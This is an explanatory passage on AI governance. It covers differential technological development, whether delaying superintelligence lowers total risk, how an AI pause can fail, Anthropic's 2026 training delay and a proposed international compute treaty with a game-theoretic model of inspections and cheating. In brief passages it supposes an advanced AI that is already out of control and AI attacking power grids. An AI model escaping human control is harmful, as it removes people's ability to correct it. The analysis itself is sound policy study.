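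Suppose small groups will be able to engineer deadly viruses in 10 years, but the vaccines and disease detection that could stop them will take 30. If the hazard rate between those dates is 0.4 per cent a year, the total danger depends on how long that gap lasts.

| Policy | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Leave both alone | 20 | 7.7% |
| Double the speed of both | 10 | 3.9% |
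| Double the speed of the defences only | 5 | 2.0% |
| Double the speed of the defences and delay virus engineering by 5 years | 0 | 0% |

Speeding up everything helps in this example, but speeding up only the defences helps more.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, built a wider programme on this idea in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, published a month after Andreessen's manifesto. He calls it "d/acc", where the d stands mainly for "defensive". He wants faster work on air filtering, early detection of outbreaks, secure software and similar defences, and prefers those that don't give a government or company more power over everyone else. This approach has the advantage of not needing worldwide agreement, because a city that cleans the air in its schools is safer whatever other countries do. Buterin doesn't rule out stronger measures, and in 2025 he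 suggested that governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two in an emergency.

The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, has similar proposals for AI. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues recommend that the US speed up technologies that help society recover from AI-driven disruption or let rival countries check what each other is doing with AI. If automated AI research became too dangerous, they would encourage companies to move resources from the riskiest work to safer work. They chose measures that would have few downsides, or be useful anyway, if the danger turned out to be small.

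### Why the order is hard to control

Related technologies tend to arrive together. Vaccine makers and virus engineers use many of the same tools for reading and writing DNA, so money for one can help the other. Suppose a vaccine programme brought the defences in the example forward by 15 years but also brought virus engineering forward by 8. The gap between virus engineering and the defences would be 13 years, instead of the 5 it would be if only the defences came sooner, and the chance of catastrophe would be 5.1 per cent instead of 2.0.

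Some research is both protective and dangerous. In 2011, scientists altered bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. Their results could help health officials recognise a dangerous strain, or help someone make one. AI has the same problem. Training language models on people's ratings of their answers began partly as safety research, then helped companies turn the models into products. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, expects AI systems to be among the best defences against AI that others misuse or build carelessly (Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). If he is right, delaying AI would also delay some of that protection.

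People are also bad at predicting which inventions will be dangerous. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and twelve years later the US dropped two atomic bombs. A committee set up in 1933 to delay dangerous research would probably have left nuclear physics alone. Inventions that are almost purely protective, such as better ventilation, are easier to recognise, so speeding up defences is more practical than slowing down weapons.

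Even well-funded defences may fail. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that some weapons, possibly including biological ones, are cheap to use and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers may be ahead for a while. For instance, AI might learn to break into power grids before engineers have used it to secure them. These risks are a better argument against relying on defences alone than against building them, since defences could still shorten the period when attackers are ahead. The argument is most convincing for superintelligence, because nobody knows what would work against a system that can outthink its opponents. Air filters, by contrast, can remove even a virus that nobody has seen before.

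### Whether delaying superintelligence lowers the total risk

Superintelligence is also a difficult case because it might protect people from other dangers. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) weighs the safety gained from delaying it by a year against another year of exposure to those dangers.

McAleese guesses that a superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of research would lower that chance by about one percentage point. For the other dangers he uses Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*. Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe per century at 1 in 10,000 from natural causes, and at about 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war, climate change and other environmental damage. Together these dangers add about 0.003 percentage points of risk a year, roughly 1/300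 of the reduction from a year of research.

According to McAleese, the best reason to hurry is the danger from other new technologies, such as synthetic biology. Ord gives engineered pandemics a 1 in 30 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, unforeseen human-made dangers another 1 in 30, and the remaining human-made ones 1 in 50. Spread evenly over the century, these risks add up to about 0.09 percentage points a year. That is less than a tenth of the one percentage point that research removes, so on these figures delay makes humanity safer.

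McAleese concludes that delay tends to lower total risk if AI is dangerous compared with everything else, and to raise it otherwise. This rule is useful but can mislead because, as in Binder's model, the speed at which research reduces AI risk also matters. If AI carried a 2 per cent risk that a year of research could halve, waiting that year would be well worth it, even though the other dangers add up to more than four times the AI risk over the century.

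A steady fall of one percentage point a year is also doubtful, because going from 2 to 1 per cent would probably be harder than going from 50 to 49. Suppose research instead removes 2 per cent of the remaining risk each year, which is one point in the first year and less after that. Binder's formula then gives a wait of more than a century, and humanity has about an 86 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch. If research removed a full point every year, the risk would be gone in 50 years and the chance would be about 96 per cent, and either result is far better than launching immediately, when the risk is 50 per cent.

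These calculations assume that delaying superintelligence would not delay the other dangers. But AI could make viruses easier to engineer, so halting AI research might delay that danger too. The case for waiting would then be stronger than McAleese's figures suggest.

### How a pause can go wrong

Even if a delay would be good in theory, trying to bring one about could do harm. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways it could. The most obvious is that the work continues elsewhere, under less careful developers or in less cooperative countries. A pause with an exemption for national security could move the work into military laboratories, where there is less outside scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. An international ban could lead some governments to cheat in secret and others to accuse them of it, perhaps to the point of conflict.

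Unused computing power could also build up during a pause. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes the supply doubles every six months, so a company that resumed work after two years would have 16 times as much as before. It could then race through the most dangerous stages, and the world would have had no practice at living with the weaker systems in between. Safety research during the pause could more than make up for this, as it does in Gan's models, provided haste doesn't make each advance much more dangerous.

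A temporary halt might also become permanent. Bostrom worries that governments might keep extending a short moratorium until it amounts to a ban. For most people now alive, a 60-year halt would have the same effect as a ban. Pauses do sometimes end on time. In 1974, leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different species, and the following year they agreed on safety rules for resuming the work at a meeting in Asilomar, California. But they were a small community, and no government thought it would lose a war if they stopped.

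Pausing too early carries a different risk. If nothing bad happens, people may decide the pause was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.

Bostrom doesn't say how likely any of these failures is, and he accepts that even an unsuccessful campaign for a pause could bring in money for safety research. His list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one. Several of the failures, including work moving elsewhere and secret military projects, are less likely if more countries take part.

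### One company, one country or everyone

The length of a pause depends largely on who joins it, because those who stop lose their lead to those who don't.

| Who stops | Time before others catch up |
|---|---|
| One leading company | a few months at most |
| All American companies | about 6 to 12 months |
| The US and China | perhaps a couple of years |
| Every country | as long as the agreement holds |

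In 2026 Anthropic tried, on a small scale, to change the order of inventions. Fist and Khan report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that more than 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed an open letter that summer asking the government to help develop ways of deliberately slowing automated AI research. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies had to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up.

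In his second essay, from November, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because the benefits are so great. But he wants laws that slow AI development. One would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.

Anthropic also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and that the delay would be extended if safety had not improved enough by January. He called six weeks substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

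The delay probably postpones dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) gives the AI Futures Project's median estimate of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues. Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using new models for AI research. Lifland estimates that keeping this up throughout the period of rapid progress would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants in law would delay it by about two months.

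A delay of two or three days would also do very little harm. About 425,000 people, or 1 in 19,000 of the world's population, die in two and a half days. Even if every medical benefit of AI arrived that much later, the delay would be worth it for people now alive if it lowered the chance of everyone dying by about 0.005 percentage points. Six weeks of extra work on security and safety might well achieve that.

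A whole country could pause for longer. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the US stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Catching up may take longer, because Chinese companies learn a lot from American ones and would have less to copy if the American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it couldn't follow the American lead.

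Gan models this effect with a follower that is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress from the leader. If the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up. In the model, a 12-month pause devoted to safety research lowers the chance of a global catastrophe from 80 to 29 per cent. But this assumes that the first country to complete the most advanced system also ends the danger from the other country's AI. If the follower's project remains dangerous, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 per cent.

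National safety rules can backfire in the model. One rule, which slows the leader whenever its monthly risk reaches a ceiling, lowers the chance that the leader alone causes a catastrophe from 75 to 65 per cent but raises the global chance from 80 to 97 per cent. The rule slows the leader most when AI is most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same stage having done less safety research.

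### The case for a treaty

Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", and his proposed laws would work within one country. Lifland expects superintelligence to need many years of safety research, far longer than the American lead. He wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the US would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

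Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further and propose a worldwide halt that might last for decades. A coalition led by the US and China would ban anyone from training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴. Training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 advanced AI chips, together worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. People could still use existing AI.

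The treaty would also ban some research, because better methods cut the computing needed for a given level of ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a training run at the legal limit five years from now could match a run 243 times as large today. Scher and colleagues think that governments could enforce the ban through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work, because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

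A halt could also slow safety research, since it would prevent the burst of progress that Bostrom expects once the system exists. Scher and colleagues would reply that a system advanced enough to be worth studying might already be out of control.

They answer several other objections:

- **Why not pause later?** Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. Once one exists, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which is much more intrusive.
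- **Why so long?** Five years might reduce the risk a lot, but nobody knows how hard the problem is. A treaty designed for a long halt can end early.
- **Would it help dictators?** Without a treaty, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence. Governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict some nuclear research.

The first answer also suggests the treaty may be out of date. According to WSOC-TV, the research group METR estimated in 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought help from AI was a large part of the reason. If AI already speeds up AI research that much, limiting only training may no longer be enough.

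The second answer does little to ease the worry about a permanent ban. Before lifting the restrictions, governments might require researchers to have years of success with related problems and to agree that their methods would work on superintelligence. A few determined sceptics could block that agreement for a very long time. This danger would be smaller if the restrictions expired on a fixed date unless governments voted to extend them, though countries might start preparing to race as the date approached.

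The reply about dictators is reasonable if the alternative is a superintelligence that obeys a handful of people. But if superintelligence turned out to be much further away than expected, the world would have the monitoring without having avoided much danger.

Scher and colleagues admit that governments don't yet have the will to sign such a treaty, and suggest building up to it in stages. AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* had earlier criticised people for dismissing a slowdown as impossible to coordinate before they had thought much about it. Rivals have reached difficult agreements before, such as those limiting nuclear weapons and phasing out chemicals that damage the ozone layer.

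### How long an agreement could hold

Each country in a pause would be tempted to cheat. Gan uses invented values for each side's gains to work out how long inspections could prevent this. A pause that both countries respect is worth 2.5 to each, and an open race is worth 1.0. Cheating is worth 3.2 if the cheat catches up before the other side finds out, and 1.0 if the other side finds out in time and restarts the race. A country therefore gains by cheating unless the chance that the other side finds out in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1.0), or about 32 per cent.

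If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m a month, their chance of detecting it within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). A follower that cheats at the start of the pause needs 12 months to catch up, so inspectors have 12 months to detect it. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that starts cheating later catches up faster. It needs only 8.6 months if it starts after one year, and 5.7 if it starts after two, even though neither side's AI has improved during the pause.

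Inspections therefore have to become more intensive, which makes them more expensive. Each country gains only 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so it won't pay more than that for inspections. At the cost Gan assumes, that buys enough monitoring only until month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months. This date changes a lot under different assumptions.

| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
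|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Both countries also do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | it can't start |
| Computing power doubles every 3 months | 10.9 |
| The follower matches the leader's computing power and copies nothing | it can't start |

Nobody knows what governments would gain from cheating, so these dates are not forecasts. In the main example, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts as planned at month 36 and still completes the most advanced system first. Cheating is therefore tempting only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps for military reasons.

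Greater fear of AI doesn't necessarily make the agreement last longer. When Gan uses the much higher risks from the rest of the model, a race is so dangerous that the leader would at first rather let a cheating follower get ahead than restart the race. The follower knows this, so the leader's threat to restart doesn't deter it. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough for the threat to be believable, but rising inspection costs end the agreement in month 10.4.

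The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, has the US and China pausing from 2035 to 2040, far longer than any period in the table. A pause that long would need much cheaper inspections or limits on the growth of computing power. In Gan's model, the catch-up time shrinks only because computing power grows, so freezing the supply of chips would keep it at 12 months. Scher and colleagues discuss going further by dismantling existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country that broke the treaty might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because a treaty that let people keep their chips seemed easier to agree on.
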